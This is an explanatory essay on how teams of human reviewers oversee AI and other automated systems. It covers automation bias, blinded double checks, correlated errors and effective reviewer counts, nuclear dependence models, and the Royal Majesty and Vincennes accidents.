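# Groupthink and shared expectations when teams oversee AI together

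## What it means for a team to oversee an automated system

Human oversight of an automated system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls these two parts monitoring and intervening, and defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Overseers need to know when to intervene and have the power to do it. In cockpits, hospitals and airports, several people often share this work, in the expectation that one person will catch what another misses. Whether that happens depends a good deal on how they work together and what they have in common.

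In an invented example, a city office pays grants for home repairs. An AI system reads each application and the invoices and photographs filed with it, lists any problems, and recommends that the office pay or refuse. A clerk, a building surveyor, and the manager they both report to then approve or reject the recommendation before the office pays anything. All three are reviewers, a term that covers any person or AI system that checks an automated output before someone acts on it. In one case, the AI lists no problems and recommends paying $9,000 for a new roof, although the invoice in the file is for a roof at a different address.

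People in the field would say that these three are "in the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this position, in which a person approves each decision, from two others. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes only in exceptional cases, while a person "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. A large organisation may have people in all three positions. In the grant office, a technician might check a year of recommendations to see whether the AI refuses too many applicants from one district, which no reviewer could tell from a single file.

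### What can go wrong with one reviewer

A clerk working alone glances at the empty problem list, takes it to mean that the file is clean, and approves the payment. This is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. The resulting mistake is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it.

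A commission error occurs when a person follows an automated recommendation that other available information contradicts. Suppose the AI recommends refusing another application because the applicant does not own the house, but a deed in the file shows that she does. A clerk who then refuses the grant makes this error. The psychologist Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report on research for NASA, describes two routes to it. The person may never look at the other information, or may look at it and believe the machine anyway. In a team, a colleague who points out the deed can prevent the error if the clerk never looked, but probably helps much less if the clerk has read the deed and decided that the AI must be right.

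Researchers also write about complacency, which overlaps with automation bias. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, describe it as substandard monitoring and connect it with "learned carelessness", in which people watching a system that is nearly always right come to see checking as a waste of time. As the AI in the grant office improves, the clerk opens more files without finding an error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, combines complacency and automation bias in one model. Researchers had mostly treated them separately until then.

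Two more terms describe the result, whatever its cause. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses over-reliance to mean accepting machine advice that is wrong, and under-reliance to mean rejecting machine advice that is right. The clerk could over-rely on the AI without any automation bias, for instance by reading every page carefully but not knowing what a forged invoice looks like. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), however, define automation bias in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which merges the habit with its result. They also discuss the opposite bias, against the machine, which matters because a team that rejected every recommendation would never over-rely on the AI but would be useless.

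### Ways to arrange several reviewers

The office can organize three people's review of one recommendation in several ways, and the choice determines what each person knows when judging it.

Team members could all watch the AI's work as it comes in, the way two pilots both monitor an autopilot. Engineers use "redundancy" to mean having more than one part for the same job, and researchers also use the term for people. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses "parallel redundancy" for people who check at the same time and "sequential redundancy" for people who check one after the other. Sequential checks are common in hospitals, where one nurse calculates a drug dose and a second nurse then recalculates it. In the grant office, the clerk would go through the file and then pass it to the surveyor.

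The office then has to decide whether the surveyor sees the clerk's verdict. A blinded check is a second check made without seeing the result of the first. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) wants blinded checks for the most dangerous drugs. Its *Independent Double Checks* describes a pharmacist who recalculates a chemotherapy dose and prepares the syringe. A nurse then goes back to the original order, recalculates the dose, and only afterwards compares the answer with what the pharmacist sent. Holding up a syringe, saying it contains five units of insulin and asking a colleague to check it does not count, because the colleague has already heard the answer. However, in a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

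Complete independence is sometimes impossible. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, split double-checking into parts that people usually lump together. Counting pills or calculating a dose creates new information, and a second person can do it without knowing the first result. But someone comparing a label with a prescription has to read one before the other, and the first creates an expectation about the second. Good design can weaken that expectation but not remove it. Pfeiffer and colleagues also describe a plausibility review, in which someone uses professional knowledge to judge whether a prescription makes sense.

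Pfeiffer and colleagues count something as a double check only if people make the same comparison twice. If the clerk compares the addresses and the surveyor considers whether $9,000 is a sensible price for that roof, the form has two signatures, but each question has been checked by only one person.

A surveyor who doesn't know the clerk's verdict can still be influenced by the AI's recommendation if they read it before opening the file. People usually do see the AI's advice first, and they then have to tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines an alternative in which the AI assesses each case alongside people instead of before them. People form their judgments outside the AI's influence, and a person still approves the final choice.

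The three reviewers might instead talk until they agree. This lets the surveyor explain something about roofs that the other two could not have known, and it also lets one confident person sway the others. Voting keeps their judgments separate if they vote before they talk, but the outcome then depends heavily on the voting rule. If a single "no" blocks a payment, the office will stop more bad payments and also hold up more good ones. If two votes out of three are enough to approve a payment, the other two reviewers can outvote the one who noticed the wrong address.

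The manager may instead decide alone after hearing from the clerk and the surveyor. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and the AI can be one of the advisors.

Real teams mix these forms. Gaube and colleagues discuss air traffic control, where each controller accepts or overrides AI suggestions for one sector of airspace. A supervisor monitors several sectors and their controllers' workload. The two jobs overlap, and Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor as one way this oversight could fail.

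The European Union's AI Act requires a second reviewer for some systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation using a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. It does not settle whether the second person may see the first person's answer, and presumably both will have seen the machine's.

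### Four ways a team can fail to add safety

The case for adding reviewers depends on their errors being independent. If two machine parts do the same job and fail for unrelated reasons, the system fails only when both break at once. Cymek and colleagues point out that people do not meet this condition, because they know that someone else is doing the same task. People can also be wrong for the same reason without knowing about each other.

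If all three reviewers approve the payment in the earlier example of the roof at the wrong address, there are at least four quite different explanations.

The three reviewers may share an expectation. A storm came through the week before, the office has been paying for roofs all day, and each reviewer opens the file expecting another valid claim. All three look at the address on the invoice and see the one they expected. ISMP warns that people can make this error when checking their own work, and a colleague with the same expectation offers little protection against it.

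Responsibility may have spread across the team until nobody had much of it. The clerk skims the file because he expects the surveyor to read it, the surveyor skims it because he assumes the clerk already has, and the manager signs because two people have already signed. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less obliged to act because others could act too. It often occurs with social loafing, which is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Gaube and colleagues came across the risk when they wrote down who was supposed to do what in an example of a hiring AI with two designated overseers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, covers only a single supervisor because its analysis of responsibility does not extend easily to several.

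A third possibility is deference to rank. The clerk notices the address, but the manager has already approved the payment, and the clerk either assumes the manager knows something or doesn't want to make a fuss. Pfeiffer and colleagues say one limit of double checking is that a person who finds an error may not dare to raise it with someone more senior. In a milder version, the clerk speaks up, but the manager quickly talks the clerk out of it.

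Or all three may have relied on the same machine advice, each taking the empty problem list as the answer. In that case, nobody was waiting for a colleague or deferring to the manager, and each would have approved the payment working alone. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise inside one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors that come from the surroundings, such as a badly designed drug label. A second person will rarely repeat the slip but can be misled by the same label. A wrong recommendation that every reviewer reads seems to mislead them in much the same way.

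These stories are worth keeping apart because they call for different fixes. If the clerk saw the problem and kept quiet, the team already had the information it needed, and the clerk needs a better way to raise it. If everyone skimmed, someone has to start reading, and hiding the clerk's verdict from the surveyor might help because the surveyor would no longer have an approval to rely on. But hiding the verdict doesn't remove the influence of a storm that both of them heard about or an AI recommendation that both of them read. Such shared influences tend to produce correlated errors, meaning that reviewers make errors on the same cases more often than they would by chance. The mechanisms also combine easily. For example, a clerk who doubts the AI has a harder time saying so when the manager has just agreed with it.

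People often call all of this groupthink. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, identifies at least four meanings in use, the widest of which covers any group process that comes before a bad decision. Under that definition every team failure is groupthink, so the word explains nothing. The psychologist Irving Janis, in *Groupthink*, used the word more narrowly, for cases where the drive to agree becomes so dominant in a cohesive group that it overrides a realistic appraisal of the alternatives. Groupthink has Janis's meaning here. It requires a group whose members value belonging to it, so three reviewers who have never met can all approve the wrong roof without groupthink.

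## What a second reviewer adds and how shared errors cancel it

Suppose each reviewer in the grant office catches 70% of the AI's wrong recommendations and misses 30%. If the clerk and the surveyor err independently, the surveyor also misses 30% of whatever the clerk missed. So 9% of the wrong recommendations get past both (0.3 × 0.3), and the pair catches 91%. With the manager as a third independent reviewer, 2.7% get past everyone and the team catches 97.3%. Cymek uses the same figures to show what redundancy could achieve in theory.

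Engineers rely heavily on this kind of multiplication. If two parts each fail once in 10,000 uses, both should fail together only once in 100 million. Downer (2009) points out in *When Failure is an Option* that this lets aircraft makers claim far higher reliability than they could show in a laboratory. The claim doesn't hold if the parts tend to fail together. On its first flight in 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 carried two identical guidance computers, one as a backup. A number too large for the software shut down both within milliseconds of each other, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

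### How many objections should stop a payment?

The office catches 97.3% of faults only if a single objection is enough to stop a payment. Under majority voting, at least two of the three reviewers have to notice the fault. All three notice it 34.3% of the time and exactly two notice it 44.1% of the time, so the team catches 78.4%. If the office stops a payment only when all three object, it catches 34.3%, about half of what one reviewer would catch alone.

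Counting false alarms makes majority voting look better. Suppose each reviewer also independently objects to 10% of sound payments.

| Objections needed to stop a payment | Faulty payments stopped | Sound payments held up |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.1% |

Requiring two votes out of three beats a lone reviewer on both counts. As Downer recounts, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed the same idea in 1956 for building reliable computers from unreliable parts, by feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. Majority voting makes sense when mistakes in either direction are about equally bad. If missing a fault is much worse than taking a second look, the office should probably act on any single objection and accept the extra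 work.

### When reviewers miss the same faults

Statisticians describe the overlap between two reviewers' errors with a correlation, r. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. When each reviewer misses a share p of the faults, the chance that both miss a given fault is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from whatever the reviewers have in common. At r = 1 the two terms add up to p, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

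If p = 0.3 and r = 0.5, then 19.5% of the faults get past both reviewers, and the pair catches 80.5% instead of 91%. The surveyor still catches 70% of faults overall, but only 35% of those the clerk missed.

Reviewers' errors overlap simply because some faults are harder to spot than others. Suppose half the faults are plain, like a wrong address, and each reviewer misses 5% of them. The other half are subtle, like a well-forged invoice, and each reviewer misses 55%. Each reviewer still misses 30% on average. But even if the clerk and the surveyor judge every file separately, together they catch only about 85% of the faults, which corresponds to an r of about 0.3. Adding the manager raises that to about 92%, roughly what two reviewers would catch if their errors were independent. Blinding the second check would not help here, because the overlap comes from how hard the faults are to spot.

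Social loafing, which experimenters have observed in some shared tasks but not others, can lower the figures further. Suppose loafing reduces each reviewer's detections by a quarter, from 70% of faults to 52.5%. With independent errors, the pair catches 77.4%. If r is also 0.5, the pair catches 65%, less than the 70% that one reviewer catches working alone at full effort.

Shared errors and reduced detection by each reviewer make each other worse. If the reviewers' errors are independent, each can miss about 35% of the problems they would normally catch before the pair does no better than one diligent person. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.5, that margin falls to about 17%.

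Correlation can also be negative, when the reviewers tend to miss different faults. At r = −0.2, the pair in the example would catch about 95%. This is a good reason to pair a clerk who knows paperwork with a surveyor who knows roofs, even if another clerk would have a slightly better record.

### The effective number of reviewers

Researchers sometimes summarise a team whose errors are correlated by its effective number of reviewers, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the actual number and r is the correlation between reviewers' errors. With r = 0.5, three reviewers count as 1.5 and ten count as about 1.8. However many people join, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

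The formula comes from averaging. If three surveyors each estimate the price of a roof and the office averages their estimates, some of their errors cancel out. The effective number is the number of fully independent surveyors whose average would be equally steady.

The effective number doesn't give the chance that at least one reviewer spots a fault. If two reviewers each miss 1% of faults and r = 0.5, their effective number is 1.33. Using that in the independence calculation (0.01 to the power of 1.33) gives about 0.2% for the share of faults both miss, but the true share is about 0.5%. The effective number also leaves out any error that all the surveyors share equally. If they all work from a price list that is $1,000 too low, their average will be about $1,000 too low, however many surveyors there are.

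### How nuclear engineers put numbers on dependence

Safety analysts at nuclear power plants estimate how likely it is that one operator makes an error and a colleague fails to catch it. Many use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, divide dependence between two tasks into five levels. For each level, a formula converts a person's ordinary chance of failing a task, p, into the chance of failing it when the previous task has gone wrong.

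| Level of dependence | Chance of failing after an earlier failure | Equivalent r | Both fail, if p = 30% | Both fail, if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0 | 9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 1/20 | 10% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 1/7 | 12% | about 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 1/2 | 19.5% | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 30% | 1 in 100 |

These equations are the correlation formula in another form. Dividing the chance that both reviewers miss a fault by p gives p + r(1 − p), the chance that the second misses a fault the first has missed. Setting r to 1/20 gives (1 + 19p)/20, and setting it to 1/7 and 1/2 gives the equations for the moderate and high levels. The match is exact when both reviewers have the same ordinary error rate.

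The last two columns show that dependence matters most for good reviewers. Low dependence makes a joint failure about six times as likely when two reviewers each miss 1% of faults, but hardly changes the likelihood when they each miss 30%.

Choosing between low, moderate and high dependence is difficult. Swain and Guttmann say there are no set rules and leave the decision to the analyst's experience, but they offer reasonable guidelines. Dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time or space, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. An analyst who hesitates between two levels should pick the higher one.

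They illustrate the levels with someone filling in a tax return. If the person adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again the same way, dependence between the two attempts is high. Adding from the bottom up the second time lowers it, and waiting a day brings it to about zero for arithmetic. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably misread it the same way the next day, so dependence there remains high or complete. A tax firm that works from a client's records depends on them completely, so it can't correct a false but believable expense. A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of a file is in much the same position.

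Little data supports these numbers. Swain and Guttmann tell analysts to use real data instead of their model wherever such data exist, and they acknowledge basing many of their figures on their own judgement. Analysts have still relied on the five levels for decades. In 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, finished a replacement for its own method of analysing dependence. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, explain that traditional methods treat human errors as fully dependent unless an analyst justifies otherwise, which can produce tens of thousands of combinations to examine. With the new method, analysts look for a specific cause that could make several actions fail, and they must be able to explain how it would do so. Peer reviewers in April 2026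 found no fundamental flaws but wanted better documentation of the technical basis for choosing the combinations.

Asking for the story seems right to me in any office with several reviewers, and it needs no statistics.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. Three officers took turns on watch, and the master regularly came to the bridge to check on them. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver began to estimate the position from the ship's speed and heading, a method called dead reckoning. The estimates didn't account for wind or current, but the autopilot kept steering by them. By the next night the ship was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, and it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket. Nobody was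 hurt, but the damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the master had told the officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They did so, but took the coordinates from the GPS. When the master compared the chart with the electronic map, the two agreed because both showed the same wrong position.

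An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS had switched to dead reckoning, both devices were calculating from the same speed and heading, so their positions agreed. The crew seemed to have several checks, but all of them relied on one source of information.

A separate radio navigation system on the bridge, Loran-C, showed the correct position when the ship grounded. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The depth alarm could have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero.

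The display also affected how the officers interpreted other evidence. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes, and a target appeared on the radar at about the right time and place. He assumed it was that buoy, although he couldn't see it because of glare on the water. It was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west, that marked a wreck. The second officer, who had the next watch, never saw the second buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track. Lookouts then reported unexpected lights and, later, blue and white water ahead, but he did not act on either report.

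The second officer's false report was a separate failure, and the NTSB also blamed poor training and badly designed equipment. The GPS receiver had signaled its change of mode with only one second of chirping and some small letters on a screen in the chart room. But the hourly plots, the alarm and the master's inspections all depended on the same data, so r was close to 1 for this fault. It may have been quite low for others, such as one officer misreading the chart, and a single figure for a team can hide that difference.

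### Can more people make a system less safe?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Each new guard might be secretly working with the attackers, and one such person could defeat the whole force. Sagan called this a common-mode error. Guards might also leave the work to each other, which he called social shirking, and people who feel well protected might take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

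Downer shows how an extra part can do harm with a hypothetical aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8%. With four it is 3.9%, because the extra engines increase the risk of an explosion by more than they reduce the risk of losing all power. Downer's example of overcompensation is the space shuttle Challenger. NASA knew that the rubber rings sealing the joints of its booster rockets were troublesome, but took comfort from the second ring behind each one.

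Sagan also modelled shirking numerically, and Bunn (2004) examined the model in a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In the model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are 84% effective, but four are barely better than one, and six are useless because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero.

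Bunn changed the model so that each additional guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force is then about 92% effective with five guards, and becomes less effective than a single guard only at fourteen. With a 5% reduction, five guards are 99% effective. All of these models treat the guards' failures as independent, so correlated errors would lower every figure.

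Bunn thought his version more plausible, since many sites around the world employ large guard forces, although that shows only what their managers believe. He also gave reasons why having more guards might make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to lose may run away, and a larger force might stand and fight. A site with enough staff can also require two people for dangerous tasks, which makes it harder for a traitor to act. But he accepted Sagan's basic point that guards affect one another, and noted that Sagan had never recommended against hiring more. Nobody had public data on how strong the effects were.

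*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later simulated a security system with Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two of them. A simulation can show that the argument is internally consistent, but not how often real guards shirk.

Bunn wanted to test this with mock attacks on real sites. But guards know when an exercise is under way, so shirking is the effect least likely to show up. An office that reviews AI recommendations has an easier way to collect data. Cymek mentions that airports already insert fake images of weapons into screeners' X-ray scans to make up for how rarely real ones appear. The grant office could similarly put files with known faults into the ordinary queue and record who catches each one to estimate both p and r. The estimates would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.

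## The Vincennes shootdown: a team's expectation against correct data

Seven years before the officers of the Royal Majesty trusted an instrument that was wrong, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner even though their instruments were right. On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 was climbing out of Bandar Abbas, an Iranian port on the Persian Gulf, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. People in the ship's control room believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. They fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board the airliner.

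The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. Two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, attached written reviews, and the three men disagree on some important points. Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, which preserved the radar's measurements and the information available at most of the consoles. The tapes could not show what the captain and his two closest advisers had done at their consoles. The team relied largely on witnesses' memories for what people said to each other inside the ship.

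The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar and computers that could track many aircraft at once and measure their height, speed and course. But Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. The crew did that in a dark room called the combat information centre. The identification supervisor tried to identify each aircraft, and the tactical information coordinator passed information around the room over headsets. The captain, Will Rogers, sat beside a senior air-warfare officer who summarised the air picture for him and recommended what to do.

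### What the crew expected

The Vincennes had joined the American force in the region about six weeks earlier and had never been in combat. Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit an American frigate, the Stark, by mistake. Crowe recalled that commanders afterwards received revised rules stressing that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

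More specific warnings followed. Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the Vincennes received a message calling them an increased threat. Intelligence reports suggested an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend. On 2 July another American cruiser had to warn off an aircraft that Crowe described as a potentially threatening F-14.

Experience seemed to confirm the warnings. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area radioed 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew going by those figures would conclude that any aircraft it challenged was almost certainly military.

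But the challenges poorly reflected which aircraft were flying. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week that July. Fogarty listed eight F-14 patrols from Bandar Abbas in the eight days before the shootdown, about one a day. Airliners routinely left the same airport, with seven due to depart on 3 July. Flight 655 was the only one scheduled for that morning. A gun battle offshore made a fighter more likely than usual, so these numbers are not enough to determine what the crew should have believed.

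### From take-off to the order to fire

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner appeared. The gunboats had fired on the ship's helicopter, and at 06:43 GMT the Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on the boats. The Navy historian Samuel Cox (2018) adds in *The Fog of War* that both ships had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders, which the U.S. government at first withheld from the public.

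Flight 655 took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late. The Vincennes detected it 47 nautical miles away, and an operator took the usual first step of classifying it as unknown and assumed hostile. Someone checked the airline timetable but found no matching flight. Cox attributes this to the darkness of the room, a difference in time zones and the late departure.

Aircraft transponders answer a radio query with a code. Airliners use what the Navy calls Mode III. Military aircraft can also use Mode III, but only they use Mode II. Flight 655 sent the same Mode III code from take-off until the missiles hit. At about 06:50, however, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit.

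The operator's equipment picked up replies from one area at a time, and he had to move that area by hand. He had selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the listening area stayed over the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the Mode II code. Fogarty thought this was the likely explanation, although nobody identified the military aircraft. Aegis itself never attached a Mode II code to Flight 655.

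The information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, the civilian mode. That should have weakened the case for an F-14, but it couldn't rule one out, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used that mode too. Another operator then typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on one of the large screens, where others could see the label but not how thin the evidence for it was.

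One of the ship's guns jammed at about the same time. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

At 06:51 the senior air-warfare officer told the regional commander's staff that an F-14 was approaching and that the Vincennes intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no live data link with which to verify the identification, so he added his authority to the decision without independently checking the evidence.

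Another officer in the room noticed the aircraft slowly rising through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told Captain Rogers and the senior air-warfare officer that it was "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

The aircraft was 20 miles away at 06:52. Rogers held his fire, despite his adviser's recommendation, because nobody had detected the radar of an F-14. He had the ship's fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft instead. A fighter's warning equipment would have picked up the beam, but airliners do not normally carry any.

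Rogers received correct figures for height and range until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the information coordinator began reporting that it was losing height. Rogers gave the order to fire within about 20 to 30 seconds of the first such report. The missiles left the ship at 06:54 and hit the airliner eight miles away, at 13,500 feet. Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

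### What the radar recorded and what people remembered

The airliner climbed throughout its flight. Many of the crew remembered a dive.

| Distance from the ship | Recorded by Aegis | Recalled by a member of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 miles | 4,000 feet | 9,800 feet |
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 7,800 feet |
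| During the engagement | About 12,000 feet, 380 knots, climbing | 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending |

The table shows that people remembered the aircraft as too high when it was far away and too low when it was close. Together, these errors make a climb look like a dive. The information coordinator, however, correctly recalled 11,000 feet at 15 miles. An officer on another ship, USS Sides, remembered about 10,000 feet when the airliner was probably nearer 2,500, so the early errors need not have come from expecting an attack.

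One radar operator told investigators that 7,800 feet at ten miles was a figure "I haven't been able to get out of my mind." Aegis did record that altitude, but not until 33 seconds after the first missile struck, when the wreck was falling into the sea. Fogarty used this to explain another crew member's memory of the same number. Several people may have read the figure correctly and later misremembered seeing it before the shot. The ship's message that afternoon also reported the aircraft descending at 7,800 feet, with a speed of 445 knots, and witnesses who knew of the message may have taken the numbers from it.

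This makes it hard to separate what people perceived at 06:53 from what they reconstructed afterwards. But they can't have imagined the whole dive in hindsight, because Rogers heard reports of it before he fired.

Operators on the Vincennes were also saying the correct altitude aloud in most of the warnings they radioed to the aircraft. The figures they gave rose from 4,000 feet at 06:49 to 7,000 at 06:51, then to 9,000 and 10,000 at 06:52. Shortly afterward, other people on the ship told the captain that the airliner was diving.

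### How the room came to agree

The information coordinator took what he called "every open shot" to speak on the voice circuit, because he worried that the senior officers would forget the aircraft while they fought the boats. By the end he was shouting. Crist concluded that the coordinator could not have been reading his own display, which would have shown the aircraft climbing steadily.

Three other people in the room supported his report of a descent. Crowe noted that it was not clear whether they had reached that view independently. It would be remarkable for four people to make the same mistake reading the altitude from their own consoles, but if the other three had only heard the report over their headsets, their agreement gave the captain no additional evidence.

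The information coordinator had more influence than his rank suggested, partly because of how Rogers had arranged the team. Rogers wanted his best air-warfare officer beside him in the Gulf, so a less experienced officer took over coordinating the ship's own air defence. That officer had learned on the job and had not completed the formal qualification. Fogarty found that the information coordinator saw this officer as weak and began to act as the leader himself, and everyone accepted the information coordinator's reports.

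Crist thought the change was tactically sound but had removed a double check on what the operators were saying. The senior air-warfare officer might have provided it, but he was also handling radio reports to headquarters about the air and surface battles. Fogarty wanted the Navy to remove that radio work from the position.

The officer had a display directly in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown the aircraft's altitude increasing. Instead, the officer passed the report to Rogers as fact. He testified, "I had no reason to doubt them," speaking of people he had worked with and found reliable. Rogers trusted the officer in the same way and preferred to rely on operators who, he said, were better trained than he was at reading the displays.

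None of this was foolish, since, as Crowe argued, a captain can't recheck every number in the middle of a battle and has to rely on his team. But each person who passed the report up made it seem more credible without adding any evidence. By the time it reached Rogers, an experienced officer was vouching for it without having checked it.

### What people on USS Sides thought

The crew of the Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was watching the same aircraft and heard the Vincennes call it an F-14. One crew member still judged it to be the "Haj flight", the sailors' name for this regular airline service. A colleague said the two of them told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. An observer on board recalled growing excitement and people yelling about a commercial aircraft.

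The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, told Fogarty's investigators that he had judged the aircraft not to be a threat because it would pass his ship at some distance and was not emitting fighter radar signals. He also considered what F-14s could do against ships and how earlier flights had behaved. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Cox goes further, writing that Carlson concluded the first aircraft was an airliner but did not say so because he assumed the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had better information.

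The radar on the Vincennes had a better picture, and it matched Carlson's view that the aircraft was climbing. He deferred to the ship's equipment, but over the radio he heard the crew's interpretation of its data. A short message saying that the crew of the Sides saw the aircraft climbing would have given Rogers a reading from another ship's radar, by people who had not spent the morning in his control room.

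Rogers might not have acted on a report that the aircraft was climbing. He had already acknowledged an officer's suggestion that it was a commercial aircraft, and the F-14 label stayed on the screen. Fogarty's account does not record whether that officer mentioned the climb he had just seen. "It's climbing" would probably have been more useful than "possible COMAIR", because anyone with a display could have checked it quickly. Later training in how to speak up is meant to address this kind of failure.

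### Did the crew bend the data to fit the F-14?

Fogarty's explanation was scenario fulfilment, the unconscious distortion of incoming data to fit a situation one already expects. He thought the Mode II reading had convinced the coordinator that he was facing an F-14, and that the coordinator had then distorted the information to match. Crist favoured the same explanation.

The evidence for this diagnosis was weaker than its later fame suggests. It came from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who arrived after the formal hearing had closed. Crist quotes one of them as saying only that the concept "could seem as applying". Fogarty wrote that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role", and he recommended studying stress in such crews, which the Navy's later research on teams did. Nobody had tested the coordinator's perception. The diagnosis rested mostly on discrepancies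 between his reports and the tapes, which could have had other causes.

Fogarty himself suggested a simpler explanation. The coordinator might have called out only the range, which others heard as height, or he might have confused the two numbers on his display. This fits his report, according to Crist, of a fall of 1,000 feet per mile. As an aircraft approaches, its range in miles counts down from 11 to 10 to 9, and anyone who hears those numbers as thousands of feet will think it is losing 1,000 feet per mile. The coordinator also remembered the missiles leaving when the aircraft was at 10,000 feet and ten miles away. But a mix-up over range would not explain why a radar operator remembered seeing a descent earlier, when the aircraft was between 25 and 20 miles away.

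The equipment made such a confusion easier. The large screens could show an aircraft's course and speed but not its current altitude. To tell whether it was climbing, an operator had to read the altitude on a small display, remember it, and compare it with the next reading. Crowe wanted the large screen to show "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty asked the Navy to consider adding altitude to that screen, and to find a way for the transponder equipment to follow the selected aircraft automatically. The Navy could make those changes without knowing whether the coordinator had seen what he expected to see.

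A different explanation is that two aircraft were confused because the computers reused a track number. The Vincennes first reported Flight 655 as track 4474. Sides was tracking the same aircraft as 4131, and the linked computers settled on that number. They then gave 4474 to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. In Cox's account, Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. The report was accurate, but it described the American jet instead of Flight 655.

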